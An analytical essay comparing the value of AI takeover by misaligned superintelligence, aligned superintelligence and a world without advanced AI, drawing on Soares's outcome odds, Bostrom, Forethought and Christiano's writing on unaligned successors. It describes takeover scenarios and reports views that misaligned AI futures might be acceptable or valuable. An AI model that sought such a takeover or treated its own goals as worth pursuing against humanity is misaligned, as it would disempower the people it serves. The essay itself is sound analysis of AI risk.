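# Comparing unaligned superintelligence, aligned superintelligence and a world without advanced AI

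## What are the three outcomes, and how can they be put on one scale?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build one, and people disagree about whether anyone should. The disagreement usually concerns three possible futures. In the first, a superintelligence with goals that nobody wanted takes control of the world. In the second, people build a superintelligence that does what they want. In the third, humanity continues without ever building one.

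Anybody with a view on AI policy has ranked these futures, at least roughly. A campaigner for a permanent ban thinks the world without superintelligence is better than a gamble on the other two. Someone who wants to press ahead either ranks the outcomes differently or thinks the odds are better. But the ranking is often implicit, and words like "catastrophe" and "aligned" cover many different situations.

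### What each outcome leaves open

An unaligned superintelligence has goals that differ from those its makers, or people on reflection, would want it to have. If such systems gain effectively all power over the future, that is an AI takeover. A takeover doesn't have to kill everyone, though many people picture it that way. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a misaligned AI that disempowers humanity and then conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas. The paper still classes this as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, because the resulting future has almost no value. Human extinction alone wouldn't settle whether a takeover was an existential catastrophe, because the AI could go on running the civilisation that humans started, and what it would do with that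 civilisation is a further question.

A score for "aligned superintelligence" means little unless its author specifies whose wishes the AI follows. In the narrowest sense, often called intent alignment, an AI tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. In a much wider sense, the idea behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, it does what humanity as a whole would want after knowing more and thinking longer. The two can lead to very different outcomes. A superintelligence that perfectly obeys a dictator is aligned in the narrow sense, but *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the value of a society under a permanent dictator could fall anywhere from about as bad as possible to about as good as possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "human takeover" by whoever controls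 superintelligence as a separate danger from AI takeover, and rejects the common view that people need only solve alignment and can then leave every other problem to the AI.

In a world without advanced AI, humanity continues but never builds superintelligence. This differs from a long delay, which would keep aligned superintelligence possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some presumably very long wait.

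In the third outcome, a world without advanced AI, humanity might last a few more centuries or many millions of years, and it might stay on Earth or spread to other stars. This outcome is not a form of extinction, but it is not a safe baseline either. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom expects the background risk to civilisation to rise as other powerful technologies arrive.

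### Better than which nothing?

People sometimes say that even an AI takeover might be "better than nothing". This can mean at least three things, and it can be true of the same takeover in one sense but false in the others.

Suppose "nothing" means a universe with stars but nobody in it. An AI takeover is better than this if the future it leads to holds even slightly more good than bad.

If humanity disappeared, however, another technological species might evolve on Earth, or extraterrestrials might settle the region humans would have used (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*). "Nothing" would then mean a universe that somebody else fills later. An engineered plague would leave room for them, but according to *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a rogue AI probably wouldn't, because it would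 have reason to keep the surrounding space for itself.

A commenter on that post did some rough arithmetic, using a model by the researcher Lukas Finnveden. If no civilisation from Earth spread into space, other civilisations would eventually reach about 70% of the space it would have held, and the rest would stay empty. The arithmetic assumes that each unit of space is worth 1 if humans or aliens settle it, and 0 if it is empty or used by the AI. Extinction by plague then leaves 0.7 and an AI takeover leaves 0. Preventing the plague therefore gains 0.3 and preventing the takeover gains 1, so the takeover is roughly three times as important to prevent. If the AI's use of space is instead worth 0.2, the takeover is better than an empty universe but still much worse than a universe left to the aliens.

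How much weight to give this depends on facts that nobody has. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a forum post from February 2025, separates the question of whether other civilisations would claim most of the resources anyway from whether they would do as much good per unit of resources as humanity's descendants. The post finds little progress on the second question. It also quotes a 2023 exchange in which the philosopher William MacAskill said one could reasonably assign a 90% probability to aliens settling the systems that humans otherwise would, and Toby Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If Ord is right, that part of the universe would be empty without Earth's descendants, apart from whatever might evolve here later.

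The remaining meaning of "nothing" matters most for policy. Here it means that people choose not to build superintelligence and humanity goes on without it. A takeover that fills the galaxies with mildly pleasant machine experience would be much better than an empty universe, but it would still be a great loss if humans without advanced AI would have reached those galaxies themselves and done something far better there.

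### Fixing a zero and a one

The expected value of a risky choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The values come from comparing gambles. If someone can rank any two gambles, and their rankings satisfy a few consistency conditions (the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms), then each outcome can be assigned a number such that they prefer whichever gamble has the higher expected value.

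It isn't the only such set. Multiply every value by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, and the rankings of gambles stay exactly as they were:

v′ = a·v + b, with a greater than 0.

The ratio between two temperature readings depends on the scale. A reading of 20°C is twice a reading of 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. The values of the three outcomes also depend on the scale, and choosing two points fixes that scale. The convenient choice here is to put an empty universe at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

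Moorhouse and MacAskill use nearly the same scale in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They set zero slightly differently, at human extinction with no morally valuable successor. That matches an empty universe only if no aliens appear, and a takeover in which humans die but the AIs' own lives have value would not count as zero.

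With an empty universe fixed at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, we can score other futures by comparing them with gambles. If a future F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and an empty universe otherwise, then v(F) = p. A future exactly as good as a coin flip between the two therefore scores 0.5. For a future D that is worse than an empty universe, we find the probability q at which an empty universe is exactly as good as a gamble with probability q of the best feasible future and 1 − q of D. Then v(D) = −q/(1 − q). D scores −1 if q is 50% and −9 if q is 90%, so scores can fall below −1 even though they can't exceed 1.

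The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect of moving the zero point. Zero represents a different sense of "nothing" in each column, but the size of the unit stays the same.

| Outcome | Zero: empty universe | Zero: universe settled by aliens | Zero: world without advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| AI takeover | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Universe settled by aliens | 0.15 | 0 | −0.05 |
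| World without advanced AI | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Aligned superintelligence | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In the left-hand column, a world without advanced AI is "twice as good" as a takeover. In the middle column, takeover has a negative value, so "twice as good" no longer means anything. Aligned superintelligence is four or thirteen times as good as a world without advanced AI, depending on the column. The ratio between differences doesn't change. The step up from no advanced AI to aligned superintelligence is 0.60 and the step down to takeover is 0.10, a ratio of six to one in every column.

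A decision depends only on those differences. If these made-up figures were right, and building superintelligence were sure to end in one of the two AI outcomes, building and never building would be equally good at a takeover probability of six in seven, whichever column was used. But a claim that one outcome is "ten times better" than another depends on where the zero is, so it helps to know where the writer put it.

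Aligned superintelligence would not necessarily score 1. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts the chance that humanity survives this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. A world that scores close to 0 may also be a good place to live. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argued that a world free of today's harms, and vastly better than our own, could still be only a tiny fraction as good as the best possible world, and that all the joy in it would be real.

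Some moral views don't fit on the scale. A person might think that certain outcomes can't be compared, or that no outcome is good except from a particular point of view. Even for views that do fit, the scale measures only how good outcomes are. Forethought allows that someone could hope for a gamble to happen and still think it wrong to impose it on other people.

### Whose welfare counts

The scores themselves depend on a moral view, and four come up again and again.

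Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. They count the welfare of humans, aliens and machines equally, if these beings have any.

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here mostly those already alive. If trillions of possible future people never exist, that is not a loss to anyone on this view.

Suffering-focused ethics gives special or overriding weight to preventing suffering. Forethought notes that, on some of these views, settling other star systems could be a moral catastrophe however people divided them up. A strict enough version ranks no future above an empty universe, so no future could be placed at 1 on the scale.

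Other people value the human species itself, in addition to the welfare of its members. For them, a galaxy full of happy machines does not make up for the end of humanity, and the panda scenario at least preserves some of what they value.

### Why the reachable universe dominates the sum

For anyone who adds up welfare impartially, the most important quantity by far is how much matter and energy a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the standard source, estimates what is lost while these resources go unused.

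Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the local group of galaxy clusters, contains about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at once (10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷). If each life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. His lower figure, which doesn't depend on whether a simulation can be a person, assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still comes to more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

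This sounds like an argument for hurrying, and Bostrom spends a section explaining why, for a total utilitarian, it isn't one. Suppose a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years. A delay of ten million years costs 1% of the total. Raising the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point gains 1% of the total. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he concludes that a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of over ten million years. Realistic delays last years or decades, and next to the risk they hardly register. (Later writers have blurred the term. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* observes that they typically use it for the cost of failed or flawed expansion, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

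Bostrom's sum counts lives worth living, whether or not they are human. An asteroid that ended all intelligent life on Earth would bring the total to zero if no other intelligent life took its place. An AI takeover would do the same only if the AI's civilisation contained nothing of value, which needs a separate argument. The world without advanced AI could also score very low. Forethought counts 20 billion galaxies within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would score one twenty-billionth of the maximum, provided the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to extremely good use. Humans who stayed in the solar system would score even less, however well they lived. This world's score therefore depends almost entirely on whether humanity could settle the stars without superintelligence.

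Bostrom showed in the same paper that a person-affecting view gives a different answer. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would deprive each living person of about 40 years of life on average. That would be a huge disaster, but he judged it to be in the same range as world poverty or disease. If there is even a 1% chance that living people could survive to benefit from settlement, reaching it sooner starts to matter, because those who die of old age before then miss out.

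Someone can care about everyone impartially and still deny that the huge number of lives possible across many galaxies outweighs everything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time. It says that, intuitively, no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. An upper bound on value would explain this intuition.

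The result depends heavily on what the bound applies to, however. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that value still grows almost in proportion to resources, and a future that uses many galaxies again scores far higher than one confined to Earth and its surroundings. If it applies to the difference humanity makes, and is fairly low, a good future on and around Earth could score close to 1. But Forethought considers it more natural to cap goods and bads separately, and on that version a future is not even mostly great if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes towards bad things. A modest future without superintelligence would therefore have to be almost entirely free of bad things to count as mostly great.

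## How did Nate Soares rank the outcomes, and what do his numbers imply?

The scores in the table above are invented, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published his own estimates. His 2022 essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, which his colleague Rob Bensinger edited and expanded, gives odds on how good the future would be in four scenarios. He ranks humans with aligned superintelligence first by a wide margin, followed by humans without superintelligence, a random alien species, and finally misaligned AI.

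Soares thinks every step down this ranking is a drastic loss, and each one supports practical advice. Unaligned AI would do so much worse than aliens that alignment matters enormously. Aliens would probably do worse than us, so we shouldn't destroy ourselves and hope that they make good use of the stars. Humans alone would do so much worse than humans with a friendly superintelligence that giving up the technology for good would be a catastrophe. Soares calls himself "pro-singularity", which fits Bostrom's reading that he wants superintelligence after a very long wait.

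### Seven categories and four scenarios

Bensinger asked how likely each scenario was to end in each of seven categories of outcome. The reachable universe, as the essay defines it, ends at the borders of any alien civilisation strong enough to defend them.

- Strong Utopia: the future achieves at least 95% of its potential value.
- Weak Utopia: it falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run "glorious merely-human civilizations", where people lead fuller lives than today and far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
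- Pretty Good: worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- Conscious Meh: worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience in it.
- Unconscious Meh: the same range of value, with little or no consciousness. The usual example is a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles that an AI happens to want.
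- Weak Dystopia: worse than an empty universe, but short of the worst.
- Strong Dystopia: about as bad as physics allows.

The table gives Soares's odds. The numbers in each row are relative to each other, so 1:9 means 10% and 90%. "~0" means a probability above zero but below 0.5%. The last row is a special case of the second, and he needed its odds to work out the second row's.

| Scenario | Strong Utopia | Weak Utopia | Pretty Good | Conscious Meh | Unconscious Meh | Weak Dystopia | Strong Dystopia |
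|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | 1 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Humans without superintelligence | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 1 | ~0 |
| Aliens with aligned superintelligence | 1 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 5 | ~0 |
| Misaligned AI | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 1 | 9 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Humans without superintelligence, no alien takeover | 10 | 50 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | ~0 |

In the first scenario, "aligned" means that humans have solved every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what we would ideally want. An AI that merely obeys its operator wouldn't qualify. The aliens in the third scenario have solved their own version of the problem, and they arrive tomorrow and take over.

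Soares's second scenario rules out radical enhancement of human intelligence as well as advanced AI. He finds this so implausible that he imagines we live in a simulation whose operator keeps blocking both technologies. Otherwise, the fact that nobody ever built superintelligence would make him think that humanity had collapsed into a permanent dictatorship opposed to such changes. His odds therefore apply to a world that never builds superintelligence even though nobody in it enforces a ban. A real permanent ban would need enforcers and might well score lower.

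### Rebuilding the row for humans without superintelligence

Soares gives 4:1 odds that humans who never built superintelligence would eventually lose everything to aliens, or to an AI that aliens had built. He expects aliens to exist because humanity seems to have appeared early. If life hardly ever evolves, we should expect to find ourselves at a random point in the universe's history, but if it evolves easily, expansionist civilisations will eventually take all the resources, and any new species has to appear before they do. He roughly estimates that we appeared within about a billion years of when life first became possible. He treats this as weak-to-moderate evidence that life evolves easily, and puts the nearest aliens more than 100 million light years away. Much of the argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose paper on the subject Soares says he hadn't read.

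Soares splits the 80% chance of defeat into 50% for evolved aliens and 30% for misaligned AI of alien origin. That split roughly matches his "wild" guess that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with their own AI. He gives humans the remaining 20% chance of keeping control.

We can check the row by multiplying each of these weights by the matching row of the table. We use the last row for humans who keep control, the aliens' row for aliens, and the misaligned AI row for the alien-built AI. The figures below are percentages, with small rounding differences.

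| Category | Humans keep control (20%) | Aliens take over (50%) | Alien-built AI takes over (30%) | Total | Soares's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Weak Utopia | 13.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| Pretty Good | 0.5 | 21.7 | 0 | 22.3 | 21.2 |
| Conscious Meh | 1.4 | 10.9 | 3.0 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unconscious Meh | 1.4 | 13.6 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Weak Dystopia | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

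The totals match the row's 1:5:7:5:14:1 exactly when scaled to add up to 33 and then rounded. The row is therefore consistent with the others, even though Soares calls his numbers "off-the-cuff".

The breakdown also shows why the row's quality is low. Nearly all the chance of utopia comes from the 20% of cases where humans keep control. The most likely outcome of never building superintelligence is a universe of unconscious squiggles, and most of that chance comes from somebody else's misaligned AI. The row also leaves out anything humans achieve before the aliens arrive, which could be a great deal if the aliens take hundreds of millions of years to get here.

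### Turning the odds into expected values

Soares didn't say how much each category is worth, and the expected values depend heavily on that. The values here are illustrative and not his. An empty universe is 0 and Strong Utopia is 1, as on the earlier scale. The generous set makes Weak Utopia worth 0.5, Pretty Good 0.1, both Meh categories 0 and Weak Dystopia −0.1. For humans without superintelligence this gives

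(1 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1) ÷ 33 ≈ 0.12.

The stricter set is based on the assumption that superhuman minds could get far more value than humans from the same resources, so even glorious human civilisations would fall well short of what is possible. In this set, Weak Utopia is worth 0.1, Pretty Good 0.01 and Weak Dystopia −0.01.

| Scenario | Generous values | Stricter values |
|---|---|---|
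| Humans with aligned superintelligence | 1 | 1 |
| Humans without superintelligence, no alien takeover | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Humans without superintelligence | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Aliens with aligned superintelligence | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Misaligned AI | 0 | 0 |

Soares's order survives under both sets. But the score for a world without superintelligence varies tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.48, and the aliens account for most of that. If Toby Ord is right that we are probably alone, the relevant score is 0.48 or 0.21, and the case against giving up superintelligence is much weaker than the essay makes it sound. Even odds of keeping control, in place of one in five, would lift the generous score from 0.12 to about 0.26. (A higher score here also lowers the break-even risk, the chance of takeover at which building superintelligence stops being worth it.)

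Soares's odds imply a smaller gap than his claim that giving up superintelligence would make the future "orders of magnitude worse" than it would be with a fully aligned one. The future is eight times worse on the generous values and about twenty times worse on the stricter ones. A one-in-33 chance of Strong Utopia is worth 0.03 by itself, so the gap can't get much beyond thirty times unless the dystopias are bad enough to cancel that value.

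Both sets of values treat a Weak Dystopia as only mildly bad, which might be too lenient, since the category runs from slightly worse than nothing almost to the worst that physics allows. This matters most for the aliens, because Soares gives them a 5% chance of producing a Weak Dystopia and gives misaligned AI less than 0.5%. Aliens rank below misaligned AI if the average Weak Dystopia is worse than −0.3 on the stricter values, or worse than −1.1 on the generous ones. Someone who gives special weight to suffering could therefore accept all of Soares's odds and still prefer misaligned AI to the aliens.

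The zero for misaligned AI also depends partly on the values chosen. Conscious Meh can be worth anything from nothing to almost as much as Pretty Good, so Soares's 10% chance of it could raise the score to just under 0.01 on the generous set. The "~0" entries could also move the score slightly up or down.

### Why humans alone would do worse than humans with superintelligence

Soares also wants superintelligence because what the future should look like is a hard question, and people, who can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, are badly equipped to answer it. A superintelligence might quickly find answers that humans never would. It needn't make all the decisions, and Soares can imagine an aligned one that sets up some guardrails and hands most of the choices back to us.

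Soares is surprisingly hopeful about humans left to themselves, though. If no aliens interfere, then by his odds, they have an 82% chance of at least Weak Utopia. They would do much of what a superintelligence would have done, "but the long way", with enormous numbers of people working together very slowly.

This depends on people being free to leave. If dissatisfied groups can always move to another star and try a new way of living, some will eventually find one that works. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that humanity gets stuck in a bad state and never makes much use of the stars. He adds that the worst societies would probably be the least likely to spread, since shutting down debate and open exploration tends to cripple science and technology.

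### Why aliens should do worse than humans but better than AI

For the aliens, Soares imagines picking an evolved species at random and carrying out its coherent extrapolated volition, the wishes its members would have on reflection. He guesses that the result would be much better than an empty universe, and that sentient sadists are fairly rare. But the values humans would hold on reflection are complicated, and a different evolutionary history is unlikely to have produced the same ones. He gives the aliens only about a 2% chance of reaching one of the two utopias, and puts most of the remaining probability between Pretty Good and Unconscious Meh.

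Soares ranks misaligned AI lower still because he thinks evolution would give aliens more in common with us than training would give an AI. Evolution selects for whatever persists and multiplies over generations, and its results have to pass through the narrow bottleneck of a genome. Social species go through further bottlenecks. He suggests that humans came to care about outsiders because our ancestors needed allies beyond their kin, weren't clever enough to work out the exact advantage of each interaction, and developed too fast for natural selection to remove the extra kindness. Some aliens may have had a similar history. But developers train AI on whatever makes it capable soonest, and Soares sees little reason to expect that to produce kindness. He also thinks such systems would very probably not be conscious.

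Soares expects developers to fail if they try to copy the relevant parts of evolution, say by raising AIs together and rewarding the ones that proliferate. He thinks biology and AI differ too much in their basic design, and that developers would get the artificial environment wrong in ways they hadn't noticed.

Soares restated the view, without new odds, in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed part of it in the comments. Christiano was answering a related argument by Yudkowsky, which he summarised as giving aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and machine-learning systems roughly none. Christiano argued that Yudkowsky's list of the accidents that made humans kind is a reason not to infer too much from the human case, but that it supports "almost never" only if we already assume that kindness is very rare. In Soares's paraphrase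 of Christiano's reasoning, the only advanced minds we have seen care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, so we might start at about 50% for the next kind of mind, and the accidents of human history might lower that to 10% but not to 0.1%.

Christiano also had a different amount of kindness in mind from Soares, enough for an AI to spend perhaps a trillionth of its resources on leaving existing humans alone. That could save everyone alive while hardly changing the score of a future in which the AI uses the rest for squiggles. His objection therefore weakens the case for expecting extinction more than it weakens Soares's bottom row. It still counts against a large gap between aliens and AI, since both sides are generalising from a single species. Soares admits that his guess about aliens doing better "can just be wrong, easily".

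On the other hand, AI learns from human writing, unlike aliens, so its goals might end up closer to human goals than an alien's would. But Soares says that overlap with our values makes very bad outcomes more likely as well as very good ones, because a mind that cares about the same things we do can also get them badly wrong.

One reader of the 2022 essay applied much the same thought to AI and gave different odds for the misaligned scenario: 10% Conscious Meh, 60% Unconscious Meh and 30% Weak Dystopia. Before adjusting for other people's opinions, the reader would have given the last two about equal odds. The reader argued that training an AI to predict humans gives it a target that involves human matters but isn't what we really value. Someone replied that an AI bent on making paperclips would also be excellent at predicting humans, and that far more of the things an AI might learn to want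 are unconscious than conscious. With the reader's odds and the generous values, misaligned AI scores −0.03, slightly worse than nothing.

### Whose values are these?

Soares scores outcomes by cosmopolitan values, which give weight to all sentient beings, however strange. He therefore says that ranking humans above aliens and aliens above machines isn't prejudice in favour of our own kind. He would be glad to see the galaxies full of artificial minds enjoying themselves in ways he couldn't understand. He also thinks it would be good for us to meet aliens, although we would then have fewer stars.

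But he holds that these broad values are themselves human values, and that nothing guarantees other minds have them. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* illustrates this with a story in which friendly humans meet the drones of an alien ant queen. The humans ask whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". The drones trade with the humans only because the humans are too strong to kill.

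Soares doesn't think being cosmopolitan means averaging everyone's wishes. If the ants were about to wipe out a weaker species, a good cosmopolitan would bargain for the victims and wouldn't care any less about them to please the ants. He also thinks that if humans could reach three times as many stars as their alien neighbours, we probably shouldn't give the aliens a third of ours to make the shares equal, because doing so would usually lose more in other value than it gained in fairness.

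This answers the charge of prejudice. A person can oppose nationalism while being a citizen of a nation, and can likewise want the good of other species for reasons that only humans have. But the argument doesn't show how often other minds would share those reasons. One commenter on the 2023 post agreed that AIs probably won't acquire cosmopolitan values without some effort from their makers, but said it was hard to rule out that fairly little effort might be enough. Christiano added that much of the argument's persuasive force comes from its wilder examples. People who are relaxed about AI successors don't expect a universe of paperclips, so a story about paperclips doesn't address their view.

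### Is the ranking true by definition?

Readers of the 2022 essay raised the more basic objection that if "aligned" means the AI does what we would ideally want, and "misaligned" means it doesn't, then by definition aligned AI turns out well and misaligned AI turns out badly. One reader compared the question to asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes.

The objection is right about the top row. Someone replying in the comments more or less conceded this, but said the row was still useful as a baseline. The score of 1 for humans with aligned superintelligence is therefore no evidence of what a real project would achieve.

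This objection doesn't apply to the bottom row, because "not what we would ideally want" covers everything from a future that achieves 90% of its potential to one that is worse than nothing. Soares claims that nearly all the probability falls on futures no more valuable than Conscious Meh. That doesn't follow from the definition, and it could be false. The positions of aliens and unassisted humans don't follow from any definition either.

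The two definitions leave out some important cases, such as an AI that faithfully obeys a dictator, or thousands of AIs that faithfully obey thousands of competing companies. These AIs aren't aimed at what humanity would ideally want, so under the essay's definitions they belong in the misaligned row. But Soares's odds for that row are clearly for an AI that has escaped everyone's control.

Another reader, thinking of the competing companies, suggested that many groups might end up with well-aligned AI but use it unwisely, each following its own short-term incentives and together causing a global catastrophe. The reader thought this roughly halved the odds of a good outcome. If the lost half is worth nothing, the value of aligned superintelligence drops from 1 to about 0.5. On the generous values, that is barely above the 0.48 for humans who never build superintelligence and never meet aliens.

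## Would a future run by unaligned AI contain anything of value?

Soares's odds imply that a future run by misaligned AI would have roughly zero value, mainly because he expects the AI to fill the universe with things that nobody has any reason to care about. He could be wrong in several ways. The AIs might enjoy their existence, or it might be good that they get what they want. They might also make things that we would value, or leave some humans alive.

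### The squiggle maximiser

The usual picture of a worthless future comes from Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, describes a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It makes itself smarter so that it can make more paperclips, and it never changes its goal because doing so would mean making fewer. It uses up what humans need to live, though it bears them no ill will.

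The new name is meant to correct a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a failure in which developers try to give an AI a sensible goal and its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one, such as a molecular shape that looks a bit like a paperclip. Many readers had instead pictured a factory owner giving an AI a careless order. The size and simplicity of the objects don't matter much to him. Giant mechanical clocks would be an equally good example, provided they had no value even to someone with very broad tastes. When pressed for a number, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but admitted that he had never considered the question before. The rest might be no better, since an AI could pursue something large, complicated and worthless.

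The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* treats this as a claim about the world that could turn out false. Evidence against it would include an AI finding it especially difficult to keep pursuing any goal except being nice to all intelligent life. Even if the thesis is true, it implies only that a squiggle maximiser could exist. It doesn't establish how often developers would produce one, and developers don't choose goals at random.

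### Would the AIs enjoy it?

A total utilitarian could value an AI civilisation for the lives the AIs lead. Those lives would add much value only if the AIs were conscious, their experiences were good on balance, and a decent share of the available resources went into producing those experiences. Under person-affecting views, strict suffering-focused views and views that value the human species itself, these lives have little or no positive value.

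Nobody knows whether the AIs would be conscious. Soares thinks they very probably wouldn't be, while the LessWrong essay *Varieties of Doom* (2025) puts the chance that they would be at around 80%. That estimate depends on how developers build the system. Language models can already answer questions about their own earlier intentions, which suggests some self-awareness, though that isn't the same as feeling anything. Tree search, which chess programs use to look many moves ahead, leaves representing the world entirely to other components. According to the essay, a superintelligence is less likely to be conscious the more it relies on search.

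Asking an AI whether it has feelings doesn't help much, because a language model learns from people who constantly describe their feelings and could produce such descriptions without having any. *Varieties of Doom* mentions a finding that models claim to be conscious when researchers suppress their tendency to lie, and deny it when researchers strengthen that tendency. This finding is a reason to distrust the denials, but we'd also expect it if training had taught the models to deny something that human writing nearly always takes for granted.

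*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025) recommends examining how an AI system works and checking it for features drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, consciousness arises when many specialised parts of a mind share information through a common channel. A 2023 report by many of the same people found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of that time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. The method gives only a conditional answer, because the theories conflict and might all be wrong about machines.

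Suppose the AIs are conscious. An AI that wanted something else would create experiences only as a by-product, and Paul Christiano doubts that by-products would amount to much. If an AI wants some kind of object to exist, and the objects happen to have pleasant experiences, he thinks we probably still won't get a morally relevant amount of good experience, because nobody is optimising for it. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. If conscious minds use 1% of the AI's resources, and get a tenth as much welfare from each unit as minds designed for good lives would, the future scores 0.001. That beats an empty universe, but not by much. (The score could also be negative, since an AI with no interest in its workers' pain might create a lot of it.)

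The by-product argument is weaker if minds make up most of what the AI builds. In a discussion under *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, one person pointed out that conscious beings won't necessarily do good things, even for other conscious machines. Another replied that no outcome guarantees this, and that a future with power spread among vast numbers of conscious, unaligned AIs could plausibly be wonderful. If such minds used half the resources and still produced value at a tenth of the best rate, the score would be 0.05, fifty times the earlier score.

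### Is it good that they get what they want?

Some philosophers think a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not they feel anything about it. If that applies to machines, a universe full of paperclips would completely satisfy an AI that wanted nothing else. This would count heavily only if satisfying desires matters even when the agent feels nothing, and if it makes no difference what the agent wants. We would also need a way to count agents, since one AI that runs a galaxy might count as a single agent or as the equivalent of trillions.

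Few people defend paperclip maximisers, but a reader of Christiano's writing on the subject said they are "not really that bad". The reader didn't want to die, but would be happy that humanity had left a permanent mark on the universe. The reader also doubted that our own descendants in a million years would have values any less ridiculous to us than paperclips. Christiano replied that this is mostly a question of degree, and that if paperclips fall halfway between extinction and a flourishing future, preventing them is still nearly as important as before. The reader answered that paperclips might be 99% of the way to a flourishing future, and somebody else asked why anyone would value a mark that nobody will ever see.

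A milder position relies less on any theory of welfare. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano described what he took the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton to believe. On this view, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and from our point of view it would be better if we got our way. But we shouldn't make enormous sacrifices for that, or keep AIs as slaves forever, since we wouldn't want the same done to us. Our ancestors also accepted changes in values that they would sometimes have preferred to avoid, and we benefited. This argument gives AIs a claim to fair treatment but doesn't establish how good their future would be, so someone could accept all of it and still expect that future to be dull.

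### Christiano's good successors

Christiano's 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* is the best-known treatment of the question. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must therefore be at least 90% as valuable as aligned AI. He guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AI in general, on its own terms, might recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align it, and that more thought could move this figure down to 0% or above 90%.

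Christiano distinguishes two properties that people easily confuse. An AI can be a moral patient, meaning that its suffering or happiness matters for its own sake. It can also have good aims, meaning that we'd think it good for the AI to get what it wants. An AI could have either property without the other. Christiano thinks the aims matter far more in the long run, because they determine what happens beyond our solar system.

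He worries that compassionate people will argue, correctly, that we should care about the welfare of AIs, and then come to be happy with whatever the AIs choose to do. Developers could make this more likely by training systems to seem sympathetic. He also worries about the opposite mistake, since humans are capable of cruelty to creatures that deserve better.

Many people feel that we should wish our AI descendants well whatever they do, as we would our children. Christiano says it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations. Optimists picture automated children who spread through the galaxy and make some strange machine version of art. He finds it equally realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo that spreads just as far and maximises profit, or whatever profit has become by then. He calls both comparisons inaccurate, but companies do show that people often build powerful things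 to do a job without asking whether the success of those things would be good in itself.

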